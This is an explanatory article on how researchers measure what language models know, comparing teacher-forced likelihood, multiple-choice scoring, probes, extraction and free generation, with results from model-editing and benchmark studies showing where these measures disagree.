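# When likelihood-based probes and free generation disagree about what a language model knows

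## What are the ways to measure what a language model knows?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model picks up many facts from the web pages and books it is trained on. A publisher may want to know whether it can recite a novel, and a government may want to know whether it could help someone build a weapon. Testers can't look this up inside the network, because its numbers have no index. They have to infer it from what the model writes or from the numbers it computes while processing text, and the usual methods often give different results for the same model and fact.

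### From a prompt to an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, the network assigns a raw score to each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

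The program then has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all", so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "all" has a 44% chance of being chosen and "that" has an 8% chance. A setting called temperature divides the raw scores before the softmax, and lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely to be drawn. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of "all" rises to 59%, and at 0.1 to 95%. The program adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a stop marker, so an early choice affects everything after it.

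The same network can also score a text that somebody else supplies. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and learns the right answer after each wrong guess before going on. Teacher forcing puts a model through that game. At every position the tester feeds in the true preceding tokens, whatever the model would have written there, and notes the probability of the true next one. Multiplying these gives the teacher-forced likelihood of an answer *a* of *n* tokens after a question *q*:

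P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

When a model generates an answer, a wrong second token can ruin the whole answer. The model generates nothing in teacher forcing, so a poorly predicted token only adds one low factor to the answer's probability, and the tester moves on to the next token.

The model's stage of training also matters. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it does little besides continue text. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with another prompt, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, which teach it to answer requests and to refuse some of them.

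Training a model to decline some questions and to reply in full sentences makes it harder to measure what the model knows. A tuned model that declines a question may still contain the answer, so *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists a "helpful-only" version, one without harmlessness training, among the things a developer can give outside testers access to. A model trained to reply in full sentences may give a bare correct answer a low likelihood only because it would have begun its reply with "The".

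### Five tests of one fact

Take a harmless fact: Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*.

To measure a model's **teacher-forced likelihood**, the tester supplies both the question and the answer "Charles Darwin". If the model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.6 and then "Darwin" 0.95, the answer scores their product, 0.57. That number means little alone because most models give fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence, as Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge*. Success usually means that Darwin outscores rivals such as Alfred Russel Wallace, or that the score exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. Longer answers tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the score by another number below one, so testers often correct for length.

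**Multiple choice** comes in two forms. Cloze scoring computes the likelihood of each name in a fixed set, without showing the model the set, and takes the highest-scoring name as the answer. In the lettered form, the tester lists the names in the prompt as options A to D and takes the letter that the model picks or rates most probable. The model has to tell the right name from three wrong ones and also cope with the format, while a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) found cloze scoring more informative for small base models, with the lettered form catching up in larger ones. When they scored six small Norwegian models under two set-ups, one cloze and one lettered, the final rankings were largely reversed. The set-ups also differed in how they corrected for length and averaged across tasks,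 so the reversal can't be attributed to format alone.

A **probe** is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers the network computes while processing a question with a candidate answer attached. It does not use the text the model would write. The tester trains the probe on other questions, with answers already marked right or wrong, and then applies it to the Darwin question. The probe succeeds if it scores "Charles Darwin" above the wrong names. Training on other questions is essential because a probe with Darwin in its training examples could have learned the fact from the tester.

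An **extraction** attempt tests whether a model can reproduce a text, rather than whether it knows a fact. The tester picks a passage from the model's training data, such as an encyclopedia's sentence about Darwin and his book, supplies the opening words and compares the model's continuation with the original. Under greedy decoding, success is an exact match. Under sampling, it is measured as the probability that one try reproduces the passage word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) formally defines both. Researchers widely accept a match as evidence of memorization. A failure is weaker evidence that the passage wasn't memorized, because greedy decoding follows a single path and can miss a passage that sampling would sometimes produce, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language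 models* (2025) discusses. A failure also doesn't show whether the model knows the fact, since a model can garble the encyclopedia's sentence and still name Darwin every time.

In **free generation**, the tester asks a question such as "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" without offering options, and the model writes its own answer. A person, or more often a second language model given the correct answer, grades the reply. One reply is weak evidence because the model might answer differently the next time. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore collected eight replies to each question and counted the question as passed only if more than half of the gradable replies were correct.

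### What the tester can reach

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows three terms from security and software testing. Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the output probabilities. White-box access opens the whole system, including the weights (the numbers set by training), the hidden states and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Anybody can have white-box access to an open-weight model, since its weights are public. With a closed model, outsiders get what the company's interface returns. The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Casper and colleaguesNULL count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box.

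| Measure | Text only | Text and output probabilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced likelihood | Rough estimate from repeated sampling | Only if the interface scores supplied text | Yes |
| Multiple choice, lettered | Yes, the model writes the letter | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple choice, cloze | Rough estimate from repeated sampling | Only if the interface scores supplied text | Yes |
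| Probe | No | No | Yes |
| Extraction | Yes, by generating and comparing | Yes | Yes, and the chance of success directly |
| Free generation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Access to token probabilities has been shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini did at version 2.5 Pro but no longer did at 3.1 Pro, which left OpenAI's GPT as the only one of the three families that still does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, and found that 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned probabilities, for at most the 20 most likely tokens. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed interfaces report probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated.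 Testers can't use teacher forcing on a text of their choosing through those interfaces.

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, testers use substitutes that do not always amount to the same test. In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of three-option questions in advanced mathematics, closed models had to write the label of their choice in a prescribed format, and any breach of the format counted as a wrong answer. Open models, whose probabilities were available, did not have to meet this requirement, which could explain part of any gap between the two groups. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests repeated sampling as another substitute, but this takes many samples when an answer is rare. If a model gives an answer one time in a thousand, a tester who draws a thousand samples still has a 37% chance of never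 seeing it. A tester with access to the model's weights can compute the answer's probability in one pass through the network.

### What "knows" leaves out

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) did much to establish the habit of saying that a model "knows" a fact. It adopted the fill-in-the-blank format, which dates back to Taylor's work in 1953, and counted a model as knowing a fact if it could complete a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". Petroni and colleagues argued that the score was a lower bound on the model's knowledge, since a hand-written sentence might not be the best way to ask. Later experiments, reviewed in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), showed that a score could also overstate what a model knows. BERT, the strongest model in the original test, could guess some answers from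 superficial cues, and it lost much of its accuracy when testers added irrelevant statements or a negation. Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU, with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, also came into wide use, as did written answers graded by another model. Current work mixes the formats. For example, a benchmark by Calderon and colleagues asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts: two that recreate the passage the fact came from, four open questions and four multiple-choice ones.

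Philosophers have no single definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues set out five, one of which requires only a true belief that fits with everything else the model believes, while another also requires a justification. The 100 philosophers and computer scientists they surveyed leaned toward different definitions. Fierro and colleagues also worried about fill-in-the-blank tests, because a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a reworded version with Hamburg, which makes it hard to say what the model knows. The most workable approach is in *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which defines knowledge only relative to a stated method of scoring answers. Under this definition, the claim "the model knows who wrote *The Origin of Species*" is incomplete unless it specifies the scoring method.

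Naming the measure also makes clear which ability it tests. Recognizing Darwin's name among four options is the easiest. Producing the name without options is harder, and one success in many tries is enough to show that a model can do it. Producing it reliably means doing so on most tries and with different wordings of the prompt. Using the fact is a separate ability. For example, a model asked to sort unsigned Victorian books by author has to supply Darwin's name without being cued.

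Current models store some facts that they cannot readily recall. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if a model usually got it right in at least one of the two prompts that recreate the source passage, and as known only if it usually answered all four open questions correctly, including two that ask about the fact in reverse. The strongest models they tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro among them, stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first writing out their reasoning. Models did worse on the reverse questions than on the forward ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they only had to pick it out. The size of the gap between storage and recall depends partly on the rules, since a fact needs only one success to count as stored but four to count as known.

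### Why the choice matters for safety

A safety claim needs a threat model, which specifies who might misuse the language model, what access and effort they have, and what harm would follow. A developer might report that a model lacks some piece of dangerous knowledge because it never states it in a chat. If the developer has also published the weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model and may recover what the chat test missed. Other tests can overstate the risk from a person who has only a chat window. That person could not use a fact that only a probe detects, or a passage to which teacher forcing assigns a probability of one in a billion.

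Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testers with too little access and time can overlook dangerous capabilities or overstate them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for such testers but doesn't specify what that means. The case for giving testers a model's weights is clearest when attackers will also have access to them. For a closed model, a finding from hidden states shows that the network holds certain information, but someone still has to show that a user could extract it or that the weights might leak.

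## When does likelihood predict what a model will write?

Teacher forcing and sampling use the same numbers. In the Darwin example, the tester multiplied 0.6 for "Charles" by 0.95 for "Darwin" and got a likelihood of 0.57. A program that samples an answer draws "Charles" in 60% of its tries, and in 95% of those it goes on to draw "Darwin", so 57% of its answers start with "Charles Darwin". This works for a string of any length, because at each position the sampler draws from the same distribution that the tester reads off:

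chance that one sample is *a* = P(a | q) = teacher-forced likelihood of *a*

Over many samples, the share that match the string approaches this value. Strictly, *a* must include the stop marker. Without it, the product is the chance that the output begins with the string, so a reply of "Charles Darwin and his butler" would also count. The product also covers only one way of splitting the text into tokens.

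The identity also holds for other decoding schemes, as long as the tester applies the scheme to the token probabilities before multiplying them. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, write out the common schemes. A lower temperature raises each token's probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. Greedy decoding gives the top token a probability of 1 and every other token 0, so a whole string also has a probability of 1 or 0.

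Likelihood and generation can therefore disagree about a model only if, between the two measurements, the tester changed the string, the prompt, the decoding scheme or the statistic computed from the results. Testers often change several of these at once, usually because scoring is so much faster. *PRISM* (2026) timed scoring and generation on 256 school mathematics problems with the same model and graphics card. Scoring the reference answers took 8.9 seconds and generating answers took 556.7, at least 62.6 times as long. Scoring needs one pass through the network per text, while generation needs one pass per token. Some of the extra time went on 34 replies that never reached a stop marker and ran into the 1,024-token limit, a fault that scoring could not have revealed because it generates no text.

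### A different decoding scheme

Suppose a model starts its answer with token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. The most likely continuation after A has a probability of only 0.2, perhaps because A is a word like "The" that many different answers could follow. The most likely continuation after B has a probability of 0.9. The full strings therefore have probabilities of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token at each step, so it starts with A and writes the 0.12 string every time. Ordinary sampling writes the B string 36% of the time, but a tester who relied on greedy decoding would conclude that the model never writes it.

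*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) found a real case of this in a passage from a model's training data. Greedy decoding matched the passage for about three dozen tokens, until the true next token was only the second most probable. It then chose the most probable token and never returned to the passage. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the passage in one try, so four tries would have about an even chance of reproducing it at least once.

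Lowering the temperature can also make the most likely string appear less often. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares the token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the probabilities of the two opening tokens change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. The B string then appears in about 30% of samples instead of 36%, although it is still the most probable string under the unaltered model. Temperature adjusts the probabilities one token at a time, regardless of what comes later. Zenn and Geiping show that, outside special cases, no token-level temperature has the same effect as sharpening the probabilities of whole strings.

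Top-k sampling can make a string impossible to generate. If any token in the string ranks 41st at its position, sampling from the top 40 will never produce the string, however probable the other tokens are. Teacher-forced scoring with the unaltered probabilities would still give the string a probability above zero.

### A different string or prompt

A likelihood score applies to one exact string. A model can give the same correct answer as "Darwin", "Charles Darwin" or "It was Charles Darwin", and the probability of that answer is split among these wordings. The number of acceptable versions grows quickly with length, so a comparison with a single reference can miss most of what a model does well.

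*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compared four models adapted to Nepali written in Latin letters. A likelihood score for the reference texts separated every pair of models. It favored Llama-3.2-3B over Qwen2.5-3B by the largest gap between any two of the small models, but scores for the overlap between generated text and the reference did not separate those two. The paper lists several possible causes without testing them. Teacher forcing conditions a model on the reference text, while greedy decoding conditions it on its own earlier output. Good replies in other words score poorly on overlap. The generation runs also had a repetition penalty and a limit of 256 tokens, which 9–12% of the references exceeded.

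The identity also applies to only one prompt at a time. If a tester scores an answer after a bare question, and a user asks the same question after a paragraph of instructions, every factor in the product can change.

Reasoning is the most important change of prompt for current models, because the model makes it itself. When a model writes out its reasoning *r* before answering, the probability of the final answer is a sum over everything it might have written on the way:

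P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

Suppose a model gives the right answer to an arithmetic problem a probability of 0.05 when it has to answer at once. When it reasons first, it finds a sound method in 70% of tries and then gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. In the other 30%, its reasoning goes wrong and the right answer gets a probability of 0.1. The overall probability of a right answer after reasoning is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A tester who scores the answer directly after the question gets 0.05, which is far too low if people use the model with reasoning.

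When a model reasons before answering, the probability that it gives a particular answer is a sum over every reasoning text it could write. There are far too many such texts to compute the sum exactly. An early experiment, *Thinking Aloud* (2021), had the language model GPT-2 write an elaboration of a logic problem and then scored each candidate answer after it, which amounts to computing one term of the sum. Sampling many complete replies and counting the final answers estimates the whole sum, but this is slower than scoring the answers directly. The sum matters for factual questions as well as arithmetic, because reasoning also helps models recall facts.

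### A different statistic

Many tests compute probabilities but don't report them. Cloze scoring, for example, reports only which candidate answer has the highest likelihood. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.001 and three wrong options have 0.0001 each, the model passes because the correct answer is ten times as likely as any other option. But the model would write that answer only about once in 1,000 samples, and all four options together account for 0.13% of what it would write.

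Rescaling makes a small total even harder to notice. If the tester divides each probability by the total for the four options, the correct answer gets 77%, and the model looks confident. *Thinking Aloud* rescaled this way, making the probabilities of an answer and its negation add up to 1. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) proves that the unscaled probabilities of a set of answers cannot add up to more than 1, as long as no answer is the beginning of another. There is no lower limit, so the total can be 0.0013 or less, and the ranking won't show it.

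Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that comparing the likelihoods of two answers can miss changes in a model's top prediction. They edited facts in a Llama model, varying a setting that protects unrelated facts over a 10,000-fold range. One common check compares the likelihood of an unrelated fact's true answer with that of one false answer. The pass rate on this check fell only from 89.7% with the strongest protection to 87.1% with the weakest. Over the same range, the share of unrelated prompts for which the model's top next token was the same as before editing fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

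Another common statistic, token accuracy, is the share of positions in the correct answer at which the true token is the model's top prediction, given the true tokens before it. Suppose a model gets the first token of a five-token answer wrong but predicts the other four correctly. Its token accuracy is 80%, but in free generation it would start with the wrong token and might never produce the answer. Liu and colleagues use "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to show why this happens so often. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to predict the rest whatever the question was.

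In the same study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 2,000 factual questions in its own words, and a second model judged that about a third of its answers agreed with the reference. Its teacher-forced token accuracy was 40.6% on the questions it got right and 37.6% on the ones it got wrong. This three-point difference is of little use for telling facts the model can state from facts it can't. Requiring every token to be the top prediction did no better. The model met that standard on none of the questions it got wrong and on only 0.5% of those it got right, because it would have begun its answers with different words from the reference.

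The strict version, which requires every token to be right under teacher forcing, is equivalent to testing whether greedy decoding reproduces the answer, given the same prompt and length. If every token is the top prediction given the true tokens before it, greedy decoding picks the correct first token, then predicts the second from the same context as teacher forcing, and so on to the end. Conversely, if greedy decoding reproduces the answer, every token was the top prediction given the true tokens before it. Teacher forcing therefore inflates a greedy score only when the tester gives credit for partly correct answers.

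### Evidence from model editing

Model editing changes a trained model's answer to a particular question without retraining the model from scratch. A developer might use it when a company gets a new chief executive. Editing is useful for studying the gap between scoring and writing because its standard objective is to raise the teacher-forced likelihood of the new answer. If the developer then grades the edit by teacher forcing, the grade measures the same quantity that the edit raised.

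Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how much the scoring method matters when evaluating model edits. They collected 19,249 questions from three public question-answering sets and tested six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. For each model, they kept the questions it had got wrong, edited in the correct answers one at a time, and scored every edit twice. For the field's usual scoring, they gave the model only the question, used teacher forcing, cut the output at the length of the correct answer and counted matching tokens. For the realistic scoring, they added a task instruction, let the model write from its own tokens until it stopped naturally, and had a second language model judge the reply.

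On average, the edits succeeded 95.6% of the time under the usual scoring and 38.9% under the realistic scoring. The better-known figure from this work, 38.5%, is the average of the six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat alone. Harder questions explain little of the drop, since success also fell on two older editing benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on one and from 96.5% to 55.7% on the other. The methods also differed much more under the realistic scoring. On the new questions, their scores ranged from 1.2% to 69.1%, compared with 84.5% to 100% under the usual scoring. GRACE, the method that scored 1.2%, had scored 98.3% on the same model under the usual scoring.

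Yang and colleagues then changed the parts of the set-up one at a time, using five of the methods on Llama-3-8b and 3,000 questions. The figures below average their results over the five methods, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | Bare question | With a task instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, output cut at the answer's length, matching tokens counted | 97.1% | 80.5% |
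| The model writes from its own tokens | 93.1% | 61.3% |
| A judge replaces the token count | 90.6% | 54.5% |
| The model writes until it stops naturally | 29.8% | 34.4% |

The effect of each change depends on the others. Removing teacher forcing lowered the score by only 4 points on the bare question, which was the same prompt used to edit the answer into the model. Nearly every token was already the model's top prediction there, so teacher forcing was hiding few errors. With the instruction added, the prompt no longer matched the one used for editing, the model got more tokens wrong, and removing teacher forcing lowered the score by 19 points. GRACE contributed a lot to this drop, falling from 41.2% to 3.6%, but the other four methods still fell by 15 points on average.

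Yang and colleagues say that scores are inflated mainly by teacher forcing and by cutting the output short. The two effects are about equal when the prompt includes an instruction. When the prompt is only the question, cutting the output short inflates scores far more. Letting the model write until it stopped lowered the average score by 61 points, and the score for ordinary fine-tuning fell from 100% to 20.2%.

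The edited models had usually given the right answer first and then kept writing. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another gave the correct date for April Fools' Day, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The judge had instructions to mark repeated answers as wrong. That rule suits a test of whether an edited model is fit for use, but not a test of whether it reveals a secret, because a reader still learns the answer when it is repeated. Some of those 61 points therefore reflect the quality of the reply rather than missing knowledge.

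Scores fell further after 1,000 sequential edits. The realistic score averaged 9.3% across methods and models, and even the usual score fell to 37–49%, depending on the model. One method, WISE, still scored 80.2% on Llama-2-7b-chat under the usual scoring, but 19.5% under the realistic scoring. These results all come from greedy decoding on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They show that the usual scoring can overstate success by 50 points or more, but the gap may differ in larger models.

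### What editing papers do in 2026

Researchers who develop editing methods have responded unevenly to the criticism. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) cites it but keeps teacher-forced token accuracy for its main results and puts a free-generation test in an appendix. After 3,000 edits to a Llama model, an older method called AlphaEdit scored 80.3% under teacher forcing and 66.6% in free generation on a sample of 500 cases. Three newer methods based on fine-tuning scored above 99% on both tests. This is expected from the equivalence between strict teacher forcing and greedy decoding, because a method with almost no token errors leaves teacher forcing almost nothing to correct. On paraphrased prompts, the same three methods scored 48–56% in free generation.

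Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report scores under both teacher forcing and free generation. On a Qwen model, AlphaEdit beat their own method, GLIME, by 98.6% to 95.8% under teacher forcing, but when the model wrote its own answers, AlphaEdit fell to 20.1% and GLIME to 77.2%. A developer who looked only at the teacher-forced scores would have picked AlphaEdit, which produced the new answer only about a fifth of the time. On paraphrased questions, GLIME scored higher in free generation (81.2%) than under teacher forcing (71.6%), so a teacher-forced score isn't a reliable upper limit on free-generation performance.

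Other groups have dropped teacher forcing but still fix the output length in advance. *HoReN* (2026) has the model write by greedy decoding, sets the output to the length of the correct answer and counts the tokens that match by position. If each word were one token, a model that wrote "Illinois Institute of Technology" instead of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" would score 75%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removes this partial credit by looking for the complete new answer anywhere in the generated text, and also checks whether the old answer still appears. But it sets the output length from the old and new answers, so a model that would contradict itself after that point would not lose marks. These scores may still be too high, since cutting the output was the shortcut that inflated scores the most on bare questions in the 2025 experiments.

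Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, compared several kinds of score on 1,000 facts edited into Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Match with teacher forcing | Match without it | Judged by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

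Gu and colleagues call both matching scores "exact match". A score that required every token to be right would be the same with and without teacher forcing, so the gaps in the table must also reflect partial credit or a difference in prompt or length. Partial credit seems likely, because the unedited model scores 45.7% with teacher forcing, and a model that produces only 18.1% of the answers is unlikely to get every token right in almost half of them.

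Gu and colleagues also measured how far each edit shifted the odds between the new answer and the old one. For RLEdit, the average difference in log-likelihood was 8.17 (natural log), which makes the new answer about 3,500 times as probable as the old. When they gave the model both answers as options, it chose the new one 41.9% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the unedited model. They conclude that the edit changed the model's output without changing what it believes. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompts differed. The likelihoods were for an answer written straight after the question, whereas the second test included both answers in the prompt. A large shift under one prompt doesn't guarantee any shift under another. The average could also be large even if the odds hardly moved for many facts.

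Length matters even when the model generates the text itself. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write whole passages about the subject of an edit and about a closely related subject. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model wrote one article about the tower and another about the park where it stands. They found little or no correlation between the quality of these passages and the usual scores based on the next few tokens. ROME and MEMIT, two of the most effective editing methods on the short tests, did particularly badly at keeping other facts correct.

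### Are likelier answers more often right?

The identity predicts how often a string will appear, but not whether the string is true. Testers who use likelihood as a sign of knowledge must also assume that models give true answers more probability than false ones. Zenn and Geiping examined this assumption with eight decoding methods, six benchmarks and models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen and Olmo families. They found that whether it holds depends on what the tester compares.

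Across different questions in the same benchmark, answers to which a model gave higher probability were usually correct more often, especially on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The strength of this relationship depended on the benchmark and the model, and hardly at all on the decoding method. The exception was IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, where base models tended to give higher probability to answers that failed. Models trained further after the base stage mostly showed a positive relationship on IFEval. The relationship was also stronger where the model was more accurate overall. The correlation between accuracy and the strength of the relationship was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for the others.

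The correlation between probability and correctness mostly disappeared among different answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 samples for each prompt and checked whether the more probable ones were more often right. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. Differences in difficulty between questions could explain both this result and the correlation across a benchmark. Answers to easy questions tend to be both more probable and more often correct than answers to hard ones, so probability and correctness correlate across questions even if probability doesn't help choose between two answers to one question.

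Making the output more probable didn't reliably make it better either. Changing a decoding method's settings almost always raised the probability of what the model wrote, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Even when Zenn and Geiping used each method's best settings, none consistently beat plain sampling at a low temperature across the benchmarks. Earlier work had found that beam search, which keeps several partial answers while looking for the most probable complete one, often produces repetitive text. When a program takes many samples and picks the most common final answer, counting each sample equally generally worked better than giving more weight to the more probable ones.

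These results apply only partly to tests of factual knowledge. Most of the benchmarks required reasoning or code, and the probability of a long worked solution depends heavily on its wording, which has little to do with whether its final answer is right. Wording adds much less noise to a comparison between short answers such as "Charles Darwin" and "Alfred Russel Wallace". Even so, a tester who wants to use likelihood to decide which of two answers a model treats as true needs evidence from candidate answers to the same question, not a correlation across a whole benchmark.

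## Do multiple-choice scores show what a model can say unaided?

Testers like multiple choice because it is easy to grade. But people rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from, so a score is informative about ordinary use only if success at picking answers predicts success at writing them. It often does when testers compare whole models. The link is much weaker on single questions, where a model can pick the right option but fail to write the answer unaided, or do the reverse.

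### How testers score the options

Lettered scoring shows the model the options and takes a letter as its choice, while cloze scoring leaves them out of the prompt and compares the likelihoods of their full texts. Qian and colleagues also tested a hybrid that lists the options in the prompt without labels and scores their full text, so the model sees the alternatives but doesn't have to match them to letters.

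A tester who scores full text needs a rule for comparing options of different lengths and wordings. Three rules are common, for a question *q* and an option *a*:

raw: log P(a | q)

length-normalized: log P(a | q) ÷ number of characters (or tokens) in *a*

prior-corrected: log P(a | q) − log P(a)

Log-likelihoods are negative, and values closer to zero mean more probable text. Each added word tends to lower the total, so the raw score favors short options. Dividing by length removes that advantage but can favor long options made of predictable words. Prior correction, also called pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so an option gains nothing from being a common phrase. The option's probability without the question, P(a), is hard to estimate because a bare answer is an unusual way to begin a text. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) therefore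 computes it after a short cue, usually the last few words of the prompt.

The scoring rule can change which option scores highest. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) lists the raw scores that a model with 1 billion parameters gave the options of a genetics question from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The last column shows each raw score divided by the number of characters in the option.

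| Option | Raw | Characters | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes control inherited traits in organisms (correct) | −20.1 | 43 | −0.47 |
| Chromosomes can move around in the nucleus of a cell | −20.5 | 52 | −0.39 |
| Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations | −30.3 | 61 | −0.50 |
| Corn plants can reproduce in laboratory environments | −34.5 | 52 | −0.66 |

The model passes under the raw rule but fails under the per-character rule, which scores the chromosome sentence highest. Under prior correction, the result depends on the probability the model assigns to each sentence without the question. The raw scores differ by only 0.4, so the correct answer would fall behind the chromosome sentence if its probability without the question were more than about 1.5 times that sentence's.

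### One answer in several wordings

An answer's probability is split among its possible wordings, and cloze scoring usually counts only one of them. No length rule can fix this. In another question that Janeiro and colleagues print, the correct option was "parasite-host", but the model failed because it gave that option a raw score of −4.2 (a probability of about 0.015) and "mutualism" −3.6 (0.027). It gave "parasitism", another wording of the correct answer, −0.5 (0.61). *Surface Form Competition* named this effect and proposed prior correction as a remedy.

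To test how much wording affects scores, Janeiro and colleagues trained two English models with 1 billion parameters each, one on a set of documents and the other on the same documents machine-translated into Spanish and back. The two models should know much the same facts, but with raw scoring the first led by 72.3% to 70.0% on ARC-Easy and by 44.5% to 40.1% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues. The researchers' method, ParaEval, adds up to five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong, and gives each option the score of its most probable wording. With ParaEval, the models scored 70.4% and 70.3% on ARC-Easy, and the second led by 42.7% to 41.5% on HellaSwag.

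The usual score corrections did not close the gap between matched English and Spanish models on ARC-Easy. The gap was 5.3 points with raw scores, 5.9 with per-character scores, 8.0 with per-token scores and 4.4 with prior correction. When the models wrote their own answers after five worked examples, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. Part of the multiple-choice gap came from the prompt, because the scoring runs gave the Spanish model an English template and no examples. A Spanish template with five examples cut the raw gap to about 2 points before any paraphrasing.

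A smaller gap between matched models is evidence that ParaEval compares them more fairly, but it doesn't show that ParaEval judges each answer correctly. Paraphrasing changed 102 of the English model's ARC-Easy answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In the genetics question, one of the 149, the third option became "Genes can skip generations", which scored −12.7, while the best wording of the correct answer scored −17.4. The new wording is close to the common saying that traits skip a generation, so it may have made a wrong option closer to true as well as more natural. Paraphrasing also closed less of the gap between English and Spanish in four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, where it shrank by 14–32%. Nobody had matched those models' training in the two languages, so much of the remaining gap could be a real difference in knowledge.

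Taking the most probable wording shows whether the model gives any version a high probability. Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings comes closer to the chance that the model would write one of them, because likelihood and sampling use the same probabilities. The choice hardly mattered in this experiment, where the English model scored 70.5% with the maximum and 71.2% with the sum, averaged over three training runs. But paraphrasing only the correct answer raised one run's score from 72.3% to 79.9%, so a tester who gives extra chances to the right answer alone will overstate what the model knows.

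### Why multiple choice overstates knowledge

A model may pick the right answer from a list even if it couldn't produce that answer unaided, just as a person may recognize a name they can't recall. It can also rule out wrong options, or work out a rough answer and choose the nearest option. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this last method from Gemma 3 27B. Asked without options for the total change in entropy when a gas expands, the model calculated about 2.9 J/K. Given ten options, it did the same calculation and chose the closest, 3.2 J/K. The correct answer was 0, so both answers were wrong, but the same method would turn an approximate calculation into a correct choice whenever the right value was the nearest option.

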